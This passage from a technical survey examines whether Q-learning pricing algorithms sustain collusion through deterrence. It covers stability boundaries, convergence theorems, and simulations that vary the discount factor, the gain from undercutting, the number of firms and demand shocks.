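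The main limitation is that both firms share one table. They always change their ranking in the same period, so neither ever tries the high price alone and earns 3. Firms with separate tables might change their rankings in different periods.

### Random errors that favour cooperation

Barfuss and Meylahn give each learner its own table and ask how much of the cooperation in simulations comes from randomness in learning. They set R = 1 and P = 0 in two versions of the game, one with T = 1.5 and S = −0.2 and the other with T = 1.25 and S = −0.25.

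They begin with learners that switch immediately to the best reply to each other's current strategy. Across all the payoffs, discount factors and exploration rates they consider, at most 4 of the 256 starting pairs (1.6 percent) lead to win-stay, lose-shift. They then consider learners that adjust their Q-values gradually but know the exact average profit from each action. From 250 random starting tables at δ = 0.99, at most 40 to 50 percent of pairs reach win-stay, lose-shift, and only if α and ε are both below about 0.1.

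The third version adds noise by having each learner estimate the value of its actions from a finite batch of periods. The learner keeps its strategy fixed during the batch, then updates its table from the results. With batches of 2,048 or 4,096 periods, α = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, more than 80 percent of 1,000 runs reached win-stay, lose-shift. A learning rate of 0.3 reduces cooperation in the version without noise, so the difference in α cannot explain the increase.

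The shares of the other two equilibria rose and then fell, while the share of win-stay, lose-shift kept rising. This suggests that errors can dislodge the learners from any equilibrium, but less easily from win-stay, lose-shift. Barfuss and Meylahn offer this as a hypothesis and do not measure stability directly. Their robustness checks also show that more randomness does not always increase cooperation, as exploration at ε = 0.3 led to little of it.

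Learners that updated after every period needed on the order of a million periods to reach high levels of cooperation, while batch learners needed about 100,000.

### The smallest gap as a measure of stability

In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) use stability to predict how much time Q-learners spend in each pair of strategies. The learners have separate tables and never settle permanently, because their learning and exploration rates are constant. Stochastic stability also concerns long-run shares of time, but only as the exploration rate approaches zero.

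Firms leave an equilibrium when errors in their Q-values reverse the ranking of the two prices in some state. This should happen most easily where the gap between the two Q-values is smallest. Without exploration, the gaps are:

| Equilibrium | State | Gap | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | Any | P − S | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Last prices equal | δ(R − P) − (T − R) | 6δ − 2 |
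| Win-stay, lose-shift | Last prices different | δ(R − P) + (P − S) | 6δ + 1 |

The weak points of win-stay, lose-shift are therefore the states in which both firms charged the same price. There the gap equals the discounted loss from one period of punishment minus the one-shot gain, or the margin by which the punishment deters an undercut. (Meylahn and Schäfer multiply all profits by 1 − δ, which shrinks every gap in the same proportion and does not affect the comparison.)

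Their boundary is the discount factor at which the smallest gap is the same in both equilibria:

δ = (T + P − R − S)/(R − P) = (T − R)/(R − P) + (P − S)/(R − P)

The first term on the right is the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift to exist. The second is the extra patience it needs to be as stable as always pricing low. In the running example, the boundary is 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5.

At δ = 0.35, win-stay, lose-shift is already an equilibrium, but its smallest gap is only 0.1, compared with 1 for always pricing low. Suppose α = 0.15 and both firms hold the true Q-values. If a rival experiments with an undercut, the firm that priced high earns 3 and lowers its Q-value for the high price by 1.4, which is enough to reverse the ranking. At δ = 0.5, the same event lowers the Q-value by 1.5 against a gap of 1. At δ = 0.9, it lowers it by 1.9 against a gap of 3.4, so reversing the ranking takes two undercuts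 in quick succession.

Even then, cooperation can recover. If there are no further experiments, the firm that was undercut twice starts to undercut its rival whenever both have priced high. After two of these undercuts, the rival's ranking reverses too. Both firms then price low at the same time and earn 4 instead of 12, which restores the original ranking in both tables. They return to the high price by the eighth period and stay there. The gap measures how easily errors upset a strategy, but the time firms spend cooperating also depends on how they recover.

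### How exploration and profits move the boundary

With exploration, the rival sometimes prices low when it should cooperate and high when it should punish. Both the reward for cooperation and the punishment for undercutting become less reliable, and the boundary rises to

δ = 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) − ε(T + R − P − S)]}

In the running example with ε = 0.1, this gives 6/9.45, or about 0.63. In the next table, one profit changes at a time and R stays at 10. "None" means that no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

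| T, P and S | Exists, ε = 0 | Exists, ε = 0.1 | Boundary, ε = 0 | Boundary, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 4, 3 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 13, 4, 3 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 12, 4, 2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 12, 5, 3 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.80 | None |

The existence threshold at ε = 0.1 is 0.41 here, above the 0.40 from Barfuss and Meylahn's formula, because Q-learning updates do not account for the learner's own future exploration.

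A larger gain from undercutting raises both the existence threshold and the boundary. The profit S had no effect on the deterrence thresholds in repeated-game theory, but now it matters as much as T. If S falls from 3 to 2, undercutting earns the same profit as before, but trying the high price alone earns less. This makes joint low pricing more stable and raises the boundary by exactly as much as an increase in T from 12 to 13 would.

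Raising P has the largest effect in the table. It weakens the punishment and widens the gap that protects the low price. At ε = 0.1, win-stay, lose-shift is still an equilibrium for δ above 0.52, but its smallest gap never exceeds that of always pricing low.

### A test with constant exploration

Meylahn and Schäfer compared the boundary with simulations of 13,680 parameter combinations. They fixed T = 1 and S = 0 and varied R, P, the discount factor, the learning rate and the exploration rate. For each combination, they ran simulations from ten different starting tables for 200 million periods.

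Meylahn and Schäfer classed an outcome as cooperative if the firms spent more time in cooperative than in uncooperative strategy pairs. They tracked five pairs: the three equilibria, the pair in which both firms always priced high, and the pair in which both followed lose-shift. On average, the firms spent 77 to 90 percent of their time in these pairs, depending on the learning and exploration rates. They counted grim trigger as uncooperative because exploration soon leads it to low prices, but this hardly affected the results because grim trigger almost never appeared.

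They scored the predictions with the macro F1 measure, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms for each outcome. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always predicts the same outcome scores at most 0.5. The boundary scored between about 0.85 and 0.95 across their main comparisons. For individual combinations of learning and exploration rates, the scores were all close to 0.91 or 0.92. Moving the boundary in either direction made the predictions worse.

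The result depends on what counts as cooperation. When Meylahn and Schäfer looked at actual prices instead of strategies, the boundary predicted very well whether both firms priced low more than half the time, with a score of about 0.95. It scored only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether both priced high at least half the time. Near the boundary, firms often charged different prices. Win-stay, lose-shift also produces joint high pricing less often when firms explore more, falling from 82 percent of the time at ε = 0.1 to about 67 percent at ε = 0.2. Adjusting the cooperation standard for this raised the score to between 0.7 and 0.9.

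Meylahn and Schäfer therefore interpret the boundary as the point where joint low pricing stops dominating. A δ above it does not guarantee that firms charge the high price most of the time.

The tests also cover only learning and exploration rates of 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2 and discount factors between 0.55 and 0.85. Outside this range, many runs still depended on their starting tables after 200 million periods. The score dropped to 0.85 when both rates were 0.05, and to 0.82 when both were 0.025. The simulations therefore do not test the boundary at the running example's δ of 0.9, or when exploration fades away.

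### What the theory establishes

Meylahn and Schäfer prove that, if the learning rate is small enough, firms keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each strategy is a best reply to some strategy. These pairs include the one in which both firms always price low and, where it is an equilibrium, the one in which both follow win-stay, lose-shift, so neither can be permanent. The proof relies on the fact that a long run of experiments can, by chance, make a rival behave as if it followed any given strategy. If this lasts long enough, the other firm learns the best reply to that strategy.

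This proof covers only extremely small learning rates. In the running example at δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the explicit limit is at most a few millionths, whereas the simulations use rates of 0.1 or more. The simulations suggest that firms that learn much faster also move between the strategy pairs, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The fact that the firms return to a pair infinitely often also does not determine how much time they spend there. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that, for a small enough learning rate, the share of time spent in each pair settles at a value that does not depend on the starting tables. Their simulations agreed across different starting tables, which supports the conjecture, but they have not proved it.

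The boundary is a heuristic because it compares how large an error must be to reverse a ranking but doesn't account for how often such errors occur. In the running example at δ = 0.9 and α = 0.15, if both firms always price low and hold the true Q-values, one firm's experiment leaves the ranking unchanged but a joint experiment reverses it, as with memoryless learners. At ε = 0.1, both firms try the high price together only about once in 400 periods. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a firm's rival experiments with an undercut about once in 20 periods of joint high pricing, and each undercut lowers the firm's Q-value for the high price.

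Meylahn and Schäfer acknowledge that the size of the fluctuations can differ between equilibria even at the same exploration rate. The boundary's success in their simulations suggests that the smallest gap accounts for much of an equilibrium's stability, but they do not derive how long firms stay in each equilibrium.

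## General theorems on which outcomes learning can reach

With two prices and one period of memory, a firm has only 16 possible strategies, which can be checked one by one, but with 15 prices it has 15²²⁵. Theorems about larger games therefore take an equilibrium as given and address whether learning firms would approach it, stay near it or leave it. The outcome depends on what the firms remember, how they explore and where their learning starts.

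### Stable and unstable equilibria

In *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, Possnig (2024) studies firms that choose from a continuous range of actions. A Q-table cannot list infinitely many actions, so these firms use actor-critic Q-learning. The critic estimates Q-values. The actor stores one action for each state and moves it a small step towards the action with the highest estimated Q-value, with random noise added for exploration. The steps shrink over time, as the learning rates do in Watkins and Dayan's theorem.

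Possnig leaves the design of the critic open but assumes that its errors vanish fast enough, so each firm learns what any deviation would earn against its rival's current policy. Firms therefore cannot keep a high price indefinitely just because they have never learned that undercutting is profitable, as they could in the lock-in results of Chica and colleagues.

As the steps shrink, the noise averages out and the policies follow a differential equation:

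rate of change of policies = best replies − current policies

The policies stop changing only where each is a best reply to the other, so every rest point is an equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable if the policies return to it after any small disturbance, and unstable if some small disturbances grow. Possnig proves that firms settle on any given stable equilibrium with positive probability, wherever they start, and on an unstable one with probability zero. The positive probability may be small, and the firms may cycle without ever settling.

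### Why it matters what the firms remember

Possnig applies the theorem to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. Producing more than the cooperative amount is the counterpart of undercutting. The price is partly random, but higher total output makes a low price more likely.

Suppose the expected price exceeds unit cost by 12 minus total output. At the static Nash outcome, which is the equilibrium of a single period, each firm produces 4 and earns 16. If both produced 3, each would earn 18. Let the firms condition their output on a shared state that is either 1 or 2. Producing 4 in both states is always an equilibrium, but Possnig shows that it is unstable if the following number is above 1 or below −1:

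b + δ(s₁ + s₂)h / [1 − δ + δ(p₁ + p₂)]

Here b is the change in a firm's best one-period output when its rival produces one more unit, or −0.5 in the example. The chances of leaving states 1 and 2 are p₁ and p₂, and one more unit of output raises them by s₁ and s₂. Finally, h is the profit a firm loses when its rival expands, divided by the curvature of the firm's own profit, or 4/2 = 2 in the example.

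In the first case, the state records only last period's price, with state 1 following a low price and state 2 a high one. Extra output makes a low price more likely, so it lowers the chance of leaving state 1 and raises the chance of leaving state 2 by the same amount. The sum s₁ + s₂ is therefore zero, so the discount factor δ drops out and only b remains. Since b is −0.5, the static Nash outcome is stable at every δ.

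The reason is that today's output affects the next state in the same way whichever state the firms are in now. If the rival starts to produce slightly more in state 1, that state becomes less profitable, and the firm tries to avoid it by cutting output equally in both states. This cut does not make either state better than the other, so it gives the rival no reason to treat them differently, and the original difference fades. Possnig extends the stability result to states that sort last period's price into any finite number of bands.

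Suppose instead that a low price always switches the state and a high price leaves it unchanged. Possnig calls this a direction-switching state. If the rival produces more in state 1, the firm again wants to avoid that state, but it now produces more in state 1 to leave it sooner and less in state 2 to stay there longer. The rival has the same incentive, so the difference in output between the states can reinforce itself.

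Whether the expression exceeds 1 depends on δ. If the price is low 20 percent of the time at the Nash outcome, and one more unit of output raises that chance by 20 percentage points, the expression is about 0.73 at δ = 0.8 and 1.07 at δ = 0.9. It passes 1 at about δ = 0.88. Above that δ, the firms will not settle on the static Nash outcome, although it is still an equilibrium.

Learning algorithms may settle on a collusive equilibrium. For a broad class of price distributions, Possnig constructs markets in which patient firms have an equilibrium with two states, cooperation with low output and punishment with high output. A low price moves the firms from whichever state they are in to the other, much as in win-stay, lose-shift. In the same markets, if the firms remember only whether last period's price was above or below a fixed cutoff, the static Nash outcome is the only symmetric equilibrium.

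Collusion still requires the collusive equilibrium to be stable, which is a separate condition. In an earlier version of the paper, Possnig (2023) gives a numerical example that meets this condition. Simulated learners that started close to the static Nash outcome ended up near the collusive equilibrium.

These results do not cover the memory-one learners of the two-price game, which see both firms' prices exactly and choose between only two. In *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion*, Possnig (2026) applies the approach to price competition and uses it to assess limits on the data that pricing algorithms may use.

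### Staying near an equilibrium

*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) returns to Q-tables and allows any number of firms, any finite list of actions and any finite memory. It first adapts a folk theorem for firms with finite memory. For δ close enough to 1, a long enough memory lets the firms sustain profits arbitrarily close to any combination of the kind Fudenberg and Maskin describe, in a strict subgame perfect equilibrium, where any firm that deviates is worse off.

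Askenazi-Golan and colleagues then prove that Q-learners can keep playing any such equilibrium. If the firms start with Q-values close to the equilibrium's true ones and their learning rates are small enough, their greedy actions never change, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. This is local convergence because it depends on the starting Q-values, whereas global convergence would hold from any starting Q-values.

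Like Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary, the proof depends on the smallest gap between the best and second-best Q-value in any state. Their ranking survives if there are enough visits to a state between experiments there for later updates to undo each experiment's effect. To make experiments this rare, the proof uses a learning rate of γ/n after n updates of an entry and a probability of γ/t that a firm experiments in period t, where γ is a small constant.

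The two-price game shows how demanding the proof's conditions are. Under win-stay, lose-shift at δ = 0.9, the smallest gap is 3.4. The starting values must be within a quarter of that gap (0.85) of the true values, and any two experiments in a state must be at least 706 visits to that state apart. The proof requires a γ below 1 in 100,000 for the strategy to survive with 95 percent probability. Even at that value, a firm would make an average of 0.0002 experiments in the first billion periods, and an entry updated a billion times would still give its starting value 99.98 percent of the weight.

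In this example, the strategy survives mainly because almost nothing disturbs it. A larger γ might also work, but the theorem does not establish that. The theorem applies equally to always pricing low, which is also a strict equilibrium. It supports the claim that firms already close to a collusive equilibrium can stay there, which is weaker than Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' conclusion that collusion is "an inherent feature of multi-agent reinforcement learning". They leave open how large the set of suitable starting points is.

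They prove a similar result for gradient learning, in which a firm stores the probabilities of its strategies and shifts them towards those that earn more. The firms play the repeated game many times, and δ is the chance that each run continues for another period. If the firms start near the equilibrium and adjust in small steps, they converge to behavior that matches it after every history that actually occurs. Their responses to other histories may differ, because a change in how a firm would answer an undercut has no effect on profits if nobody undercuts.

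### Convergence from any starting table

A different algorithm can remove the dependence on the starting point. Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*. Each firm keeps its policy fixed for a long batch of periods, as in Barfuss and Meylahn's batch simulations, so its rivals can estimate their Q-values accurately. After each batch, each firm randomly either keeps the table that guides its prices or moves it a fraction α towards the new estimates. One firm can therefore sometimes move all the way to a best reply while the others keep their tables unchanged.

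Martucci and colleagues prove a result for games in which, from every combination of strategies, some sequence of such one-firm moves leads to an equilibrium. If the batches are long enough, the firms will be at an equilibrium with high probability at every sufficiently late date, wherever they started. The firms keep exploring throughout, so this is an equilibrium between firms that sometimes choose at random.

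The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the learners reach. Martucci and colleagues study this by reducing the memory of the two-price game to two states, "both priced high" and "at least one priced low". This leaves always pricing low as an equilibrium, along with grim trigger for some discount factors. Where both exist, they bound how often very gradual updating leads to each. The bounds depend on the gaps between the Q-values of the two prices, which depend on δ and the profits. Lowering α makes whichever equilibrium the gaps favour more likely, so gradual updating has no built-in tendency towards cooperation.

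### When exploration depends on profit

Wang and Wu obtain a sharper prediction from a learning rule that differs much more from Q-learning. Each firm holds an explicit belief about what its rivals do in every state. It calculates the discounted value of each action under that belief and chooses one by a softmax rule. All firms keep their policies fixed for a long stretch of play, called an epoch. Then some firms, chosen at random, test statistically whether their beliefs fit what they observed.

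A firm whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the firm may still explore by replacing it, but does so less often when it expects higher profits. For example, it might explore with probability ξ^(V/100), where ξ is a small number and V is its expected discounted profit. In the two-price game at δ = 0.9, V is about 100 when both firms price high and 40 when both price low. At ξ = 0.01, the firm explores with a probability of 1 percent at the high price and 16 percent at the low price. At ξ = 0.0001, the probabilities fall to 0.01 percent and 2.5 percent, so exploration is about 250 times as likely at the low price as at the high price.

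Wang and Wu assume that, in any equilibrium, a single exploring firm can draw a belief that changes its behavior so much that every firm's belief becomes wrong. All the firms may then draw new beliefs, and any other equilibrium can follow. Equilibria therefore differ mainly in how soon some firm starts to explore, and the firm with the lowest profit is the most likely to do so. As ξ approaches zero, the firms spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria that give the worst-off firm the highest possible profit. If the firms' exploration rules differ, the selected equilibria can favor some firms over others.

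Longer memory cannot lower this minimum, as measured by the firms' beliefs. A firm that remembers three periods can ignore the oldest and play as if it remembered two, so longer memory only adds equilibria.

Wang and Wu study Cournot competition in which firms observe a noisy signal of everyone's output. They prove that if memory is long enough, δ is high enough and the noise is small enough, some learning parameters make every stochastically stable outcome collusive. The worst-off firm then earns more than the lowest profit at the static Nash outcome. For identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level if equal outputs can achieve it.

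The proof first constructs an equilibrium with temporary punishments. The firms produce the cooperative amounts unless a recent signal pointed to a deviation, in which case they produce the Nash amounts. In the example above, a firm that produces 4.5 while its rival produces 3 earns 20.25, a gain of 2.25 over cooperating. Each period of punishment costs it only 2, so the firms need to remember at least two periods. Without noise, two periods deter the deviation if δ is at least about 0.67. The existence of this equilibrium guarantees only that the selected outcome is at least about as good for the worst-off firm, so the firms may learn a different plan.

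Wang and Wu's firms know or can do several things that a standard Q-learner cannot:

- They know how profits and future signals depend on everyone's output, so they can calculate a best reply. A Q-learner has to estimate values from the profits it receives.
- They start and end their epochs together, and they restart the game repeatedly to collect data on its first periods. A Q-learner updates its table after every period.
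- When they explore, they can replace a whole policy, and they do so less often when profits are high. An epsilon-greedy learner tries one price in one state, at a rate that does not depend on profit.

Wang and Wu acknowledge that their method needs model information and coordination, and that it scales poorly as memory grows. With 13 possible outputs, two firms and two periods of memory, each firm needs a belief about its rival for each of more than 28,000 histories, even without noise. The theorem shows that a learning rule can make collusion the only long-run outcome even if joint profit is not its objective, but it does not predict that Q-learners would collude under the same conditions.

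### Why the memoryless result is compatible

Xu and Zhao proved that memoryless Q-learners end up at the Nash price in the long run. The table compares their result with the other theorems.

| | Memory | Exploration | Long-run result | Role of δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possnig | A shared state | Constant noise, but ever smaller steps | From any start, a positive chance of reaching each stable equilibrium | Can change which equilibria are stable |
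| Askenazi-Golan and colleagues | Any finite number of periods | Fades | From a nearby start, firms probably stay at a strict equilibrium | Must be high enough for the equilibrium to exist |
| Martucci and colleagues | Any finite set of states | Constant | From any start, firms probably reach some equilibrium | Affects which equilibria exist and how often firms reach them |
| Wang and Wu | Any finite number of signals | Rarer at high profits | From any start, the best equilibrium for the worst-off firm | Must be high enough for punishments to deter |
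| Xu and Zhao | None | Constant, at an ever lower rate | From any start, the Nash price | Affects only the speed |

Memory accounts for much of the difference, because without it the firms in Xu and Zhao's games have no equilibrium above the Nash price to converge to. Similarly, in Possnig's framework, firms in Cournot competition with only one state converge to the static Nash outcome with probability 1.

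The theorems also differ in how long they assume exploration continues. Xu and Zhao note that Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' result is local, whereas theirs holds from any starting table if exploration persists. If exploration fades, firms may never go through the series of experiments that would move them away from an equilibrium, but at a constant exploration rate such a series eventually occurs. This also applies to learners with memory. Meylahn and Schäfer found that memory-one learners with constant exploration keep moving between equilibria, including cooperative ones that would be stable under the local theorem if exploration faded.

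Xu and Zhao, like Wang and Wu, use stochastic stability, but exploration has different effects in the two models. In Xu and Zhao's model, the Q-learners have no memory, and rare exploration favours the Nash price because they leave it only when they experiment at the same time. In Wang and Wu's model, one firm alone can upset any equilibrium, but it is least likely to do so when profits are high, which favours collusion. If the firms had no memory, Wang and Wu's rule would also lead to the low price in the two-price game, because that would be the only equilibrium.

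## Simulations that vary the discount factor and the gain from undercutting

The theorems show which outcomes learning can reach, but they rarely show how often ordinary Q-learners reach them at a given discount factor δ. Researchers can measure this in simulations by training many pairs of firms, then changing δ or the profits and training new pairs. If the learned values reflect deterrence, cooperation should become more common as δ rises and less common as the gain from undercutting grows.

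### The threshold in the standard market

Most of these simulations start from the market of Calvano and colleagues, in which two firms choose among 15 prices, remember last period's prices and explore less and less. Demand follows a logit formula, which economists often use for products that are similar but not identical. If a firm charges p and its rival charges p′, the firm's share of potential buyers is

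e^(4(2 − p)) / [e^(4(2 − p)) + e^(4(2 − p′)) + 1]

The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. When both firms charge the monopoly price of about 1.925, each sells to 36 percent of consumers and 27 percent buy nothing. If one firm cuts its price to 1.66, its share rises to 62 percent. Just over half of the added customers come from the rival, and the rest would otherwise have bought nothing.

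With a unit cost of 1, these shares give profits of T = 0.412, R = 0.3375 and P = 0.223. The grim-trigger threshold at the monopoly price is therefore

(0.412 − 0.3375)/(0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.39

Milder punishments require more patience. The threshold would be 0.65 if the firms returned to the monopoly price after one period at the Nash price, and 0.45 if they returned after two.

Under grim trigger, firms with a discount factor below 0.39 can still sustain cooperative prices below the monopoly price, so theory does not predict a jump from competitive to monopoly profits at 0.39. The usual measure is a collusion index that equals 0 if the firms earn the Nash profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit. At δ = 0.1, grim trigger can sustain a price of about 1.61, which gives an index of 0.45. The highest sustainable index is already 0.95 at δ = 0.3, and it is 1 from δ = 0.39 upwards.

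### A slope instead of a jump

Calvano and colleagues varied δ at a learning rate of 0.15, with 1,000 runs for each setting. The average index was 0.85 at their usual δ of 0.95 and fell smoothly as δ fell, to 0.16 at δ = 0.35. They point out that the decline began well above the grim-trigger threshold.

An index of 0.16 is close to competitive in this market, because the 15 prices do not include the exact Nash price, and two firms that settled on the next price above it would have an index of about 0.12. However, the index rose slightly as δ fell below 0.35, and deterrence cannot explain that rise.

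Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, repeated the exercise with 1,800 runs at six discount factors. They used the same learning rate and exploration schedule, but chose the 15 prices to include the exact Nash and monopoly prices. The table compares their average index with the highest index that grim trigger could sustain if firms could choose any price. It also gives the price that would produce the average index if every firm charged it, and the time a Q-value takes to move halfway to its true value when the firm keeps charging the same price and earning the same profit.

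| δ | Average index | Equivalent common price | Highest index under grim trigger | Periods to halve an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.53 | 0.45 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 1.53 | 0.95 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 1.54 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 1.57 | 1 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 1.65 | 1 | 46 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.68 | 1 | 92 |

The average index rises by only 0.03 as the discount factor increases from 0.3 to 0.5, a range that includes the threshold near 0.39. It rises by 0.11 from 0.5 to 0.7 and by 0.23 from 0.7 to 0.9, so most of the increase comes where grim trigger could already sustain the monopoly price. Six discount factors are too few to trace the curve in detail, but they almost rule out a jump near the threshold.

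Grim trigger may be the wrong benchmark. Calvano and colleagues never observed it in their runs, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn report that learning does not produce it in theirs. The algorithms return to high prices after a limited punishment. The thresholds for short punishments, 0.45 and 0.65, lie closer to the range where the index starts to climb, but they assume that the punishing firms charge the Nash price. The learned punishments are usually milder and last longer.

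The two sweeps also have different averages at δ = 0.95, 0.85 and 0.65. One likely reason is that the researchers measured profits at different stages of learning. Calvano and colleagues waited until the firms' strategies had stopped changing. Eschenbaum and Meylahn stopped every run after a million periods and averaged profits over the last 100. Each firm still had a 1.8 percent chance of exploring in each period at that stage, so three or four experiments would typically fall within those 100 periods, and each could set off several periods of lower prices.

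### Whether the strategies change too

Eschenbaum and Meylahn also examined the trained strategies, because a higher average profit does not show why firms keep their prices up. They drew each pair of strategies as a graph with 225 points, one for every combination of last period's prices, and an arrow from each point to the prices that would follow. From most points, the arrows eventually lead to the same long-run prices. If the firms punish deviations before they resume cooperation, many of the routes back to those prices should pass through the same low-price state.

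To check this reasoning, they first examined a version of the market with only three prices, for which all 101 equilibria are known. In the fully collusive equilibria, between five and eight of the eight states outside the long-run prices lead through a single state. The competitive equilibria have no such bottleneck.

In the trained pairs, the correlation between the size of the largest bottleneck and the collusion index rose from 0.06 at δ = 0.1 to 0.27 at 0.5, 0.48 at 0.7 and 0.73 at 0.95. Among the most profitable pairs at δ = 0.95 (those with an index above 0.8), the median bottleneck lay on the way back from 223 of 224 states. This fits the idea that patient learners keep prices high through punishment and impatient ones do not. Part of the trend may be statistical, since profits hardly vary between runs at low δ, leaving little for the bottlenecks to explain. Eschenbaum and Meylahn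 also warn that a bottleneck can be an arbitrary response in a state the firms rarely visited, and a bottleneck alone does not show that an undercut loses money.

Another of their experiments kept δ at 0.95 but paired firms that had trained in separate runs. Across 500 such pairs, competing without further learning, the average index fell from 0.65 to 0.14. Each firm had learned to respond to one particular rival, and its strategy produced nearly competitive profits against another. A high discount factor during training is therefore not enough for cooperation, even between firms that had each learned to cooperate with a different rival.

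Eschenbaum and Meylahn also tried decentralized Q-learning, in which firms revise their strategies only after each batch of periods. With five possible prices, the average index rose from −0.03 at δ = 0.1 to 0.56 at δ = 0.9, so the increase with δ is not unique to the standard algorithm. The index of 0.20 that remained at low δ under the standard algorithm may be specific to that algorithm, because the index was near zero here, but the number of prices also changed.

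### What else changes with the discount factor

Varying δ does not isolate deterrence, because in Q-learning δ affects both the weight of future profits and how fast the Q-values change. Each update closes a fraction α(1 − δ) of the remaining error. At α = 0.15, that fraction is 13.5 percent for δ = 0.1 and 0.75 percent for δ = 0.95. If the firm happens to earn double its usual profit in one period, its Q-value rises by that same fraction.

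Calvano and colleagues explain the upturn at low δ by faster updating, which can disrupt learning when firms explore a lot. They also found that the index starts to fall again as δ approaches 1, where Q-learning is known to perform poorly. A higher δ can also keep prices high without any threat of punishment, because memoryless learners must then undercut more times before their learned values reflect the gain.

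Adjusting the learning rate does not solve the problem, because the less patient firms would also learn much less about undercutting. To keep α(1 − δ) at 0.0075 when δ falls from 0.95 to 0.5, a researcher would have to lower α from 0.15 to 0.015, which would give each trial of a price a tenth of its former weight. After 20 trials, roughly the number of random visits each entry receives in the main experiment, the starting value would still account for 74 percent of the Q-value instead of 4 percent.

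Removing memory tests deterrence more directly than the sweep over δ, because firms that cannot see past prices cannot punish, and δ stays the same. Calvano and colleagues found that memoryless learners in their market earned only slightly more than the price grid alone would explain. But removing memory also gives learners far more opportunity to discover that undercutting pays, which could also lower their profits. A memoryless firm has 15 table entries instead of 3,375, so on the same exploration schedule it would try each price about 16,700 times at random, compared with about 20 times per entry with memory.

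### More competitors and a larger gain

One way to vary the gain from undercutting while holding δ fixed is to add firms, because an undercutter then has more rivals to take customers from. The next table applies the logit formula to markets with two, three and four firms and compares the grim-trigger threshold with the average index that Calvano and colleagues found at δ = 0.95.

| Firms | Gain from the best undercut, relative to R | Grim-trigger threshold | Average index | Entries in each Q-table |
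|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 0.39 | 0.85 | 3,375 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.49 | 0.64 | About 50,000 |
| 4 | 77% | 0.56 | 0.56 | Over 750,000 |

The decline is in the direction deterrence would predict, although all three thresholds are far below 0.95. Part of it, however, is due to poor learning in larger tables rather than to the larger gain from undercutting. Each extra firm multiplies the number of entries by 15, and because the exploration schedule is unchanged, the firms try each entry much less often. When Calvano and colleagues let three firms explore more and learn more slowly, the index rose to nearly 0.75, recovering about half of what it had lost.

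### Demand that rises and falls

The gain from undercutting also changes with demand. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, argued that firms may find it harder to sustain high prices when demand is strong. A firm that undercuts in a boom captures unusually large sales and is punished later, when demand is likely to be closer to normal.

In the two-price game, suppose that one period in five is a boom in which all profits triple, and that profits are half their usual size the rest of the time. Booms occur at random, and the firms see the state of demand before they set prices. Average profits are the same as before, so a permanent switch to low prices still costs 6 per period on average. An undercut gains 6 in a boom and 1 at other times. Under grim trigger, the firms can price high in every period only if

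6 ≤ 6δ/(1 − δ)

which requires a δ of at least 0.5. If they price high only outside booms, there is less future profit to lose, 2.4 per period on average, but the gain they have to deter is only 1. The threshold is then 0.29. Firms with a δ between 0.29 and 0.5 can therefore cooperate in ordinary periods but must price low in booms.

When Calvano and colleagues added random demand shocks that the firms could not see in advance, and so could not adjust to, the average index fell only from 0.85 to 0.80. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) lets Q-learners condition their prices on the state of demand, as firms might if they both received data from the same third party.

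In the May 2025 version of Ye's study, learners with high discount factors charge the same price, above the competitive level, whatever the state of demand. Ye finds that collusive strategies sustain this rigid price. A later version changed the findings, so the pattern may not be robust.

In Rotemberg and Saloner's argument, firms that are patient enough can keep a constant high price. In the two-price game, firms with a δ above 0.5 can price high even in booms. Prices are lower in booms only when firms are too impatient to resist the larger gain from undercutting, so a constant price among patient learners does not test that prediction.

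### Q-learners and people in the same game

Economists have studied how people cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma for decades, and their results provide a benchmark for the algorithms. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) placed Q-learners and human participants in the same twelve versions of the game, which combined four discount factors (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95) with three values of R, the profit from joint cooperation (32, 40 and 48). The other payoffs stayed fixed at T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. A higher R reduces the gain from undercutting (T − R) and increases the loss from punishment (R − P).

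The thresholds from earlier sections differ widely across the three values of R. The last column gives Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary. Above it, joint low pricing should no longer dominate among learners that explore at a very low constant rate. "None" means no δ below 1 is high enough.

| R | Gain T − R | Loss R − P | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift | Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
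| 32 | 18 | 7 | 0.72 | None | None |
| 40 | 10 | 15 | 0.40 | 0.67 | None |
| 48 | 2 | 23 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.65 |

Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in eleven of the twelve versions, all except R = 32 with δ = 0.5. But with the learning settings of Calvano and colleagues, the algorithms cooperated less than people in all twelve, and significantly less in eight. When R and δ were both low, the algorithms never cooperated, while people occasionally did. When Kasberger and colleagues made the algorithms explore more, people still cooperated more at low and intermediate values of R and δ, but the algorithms cooperated more when both were very high.

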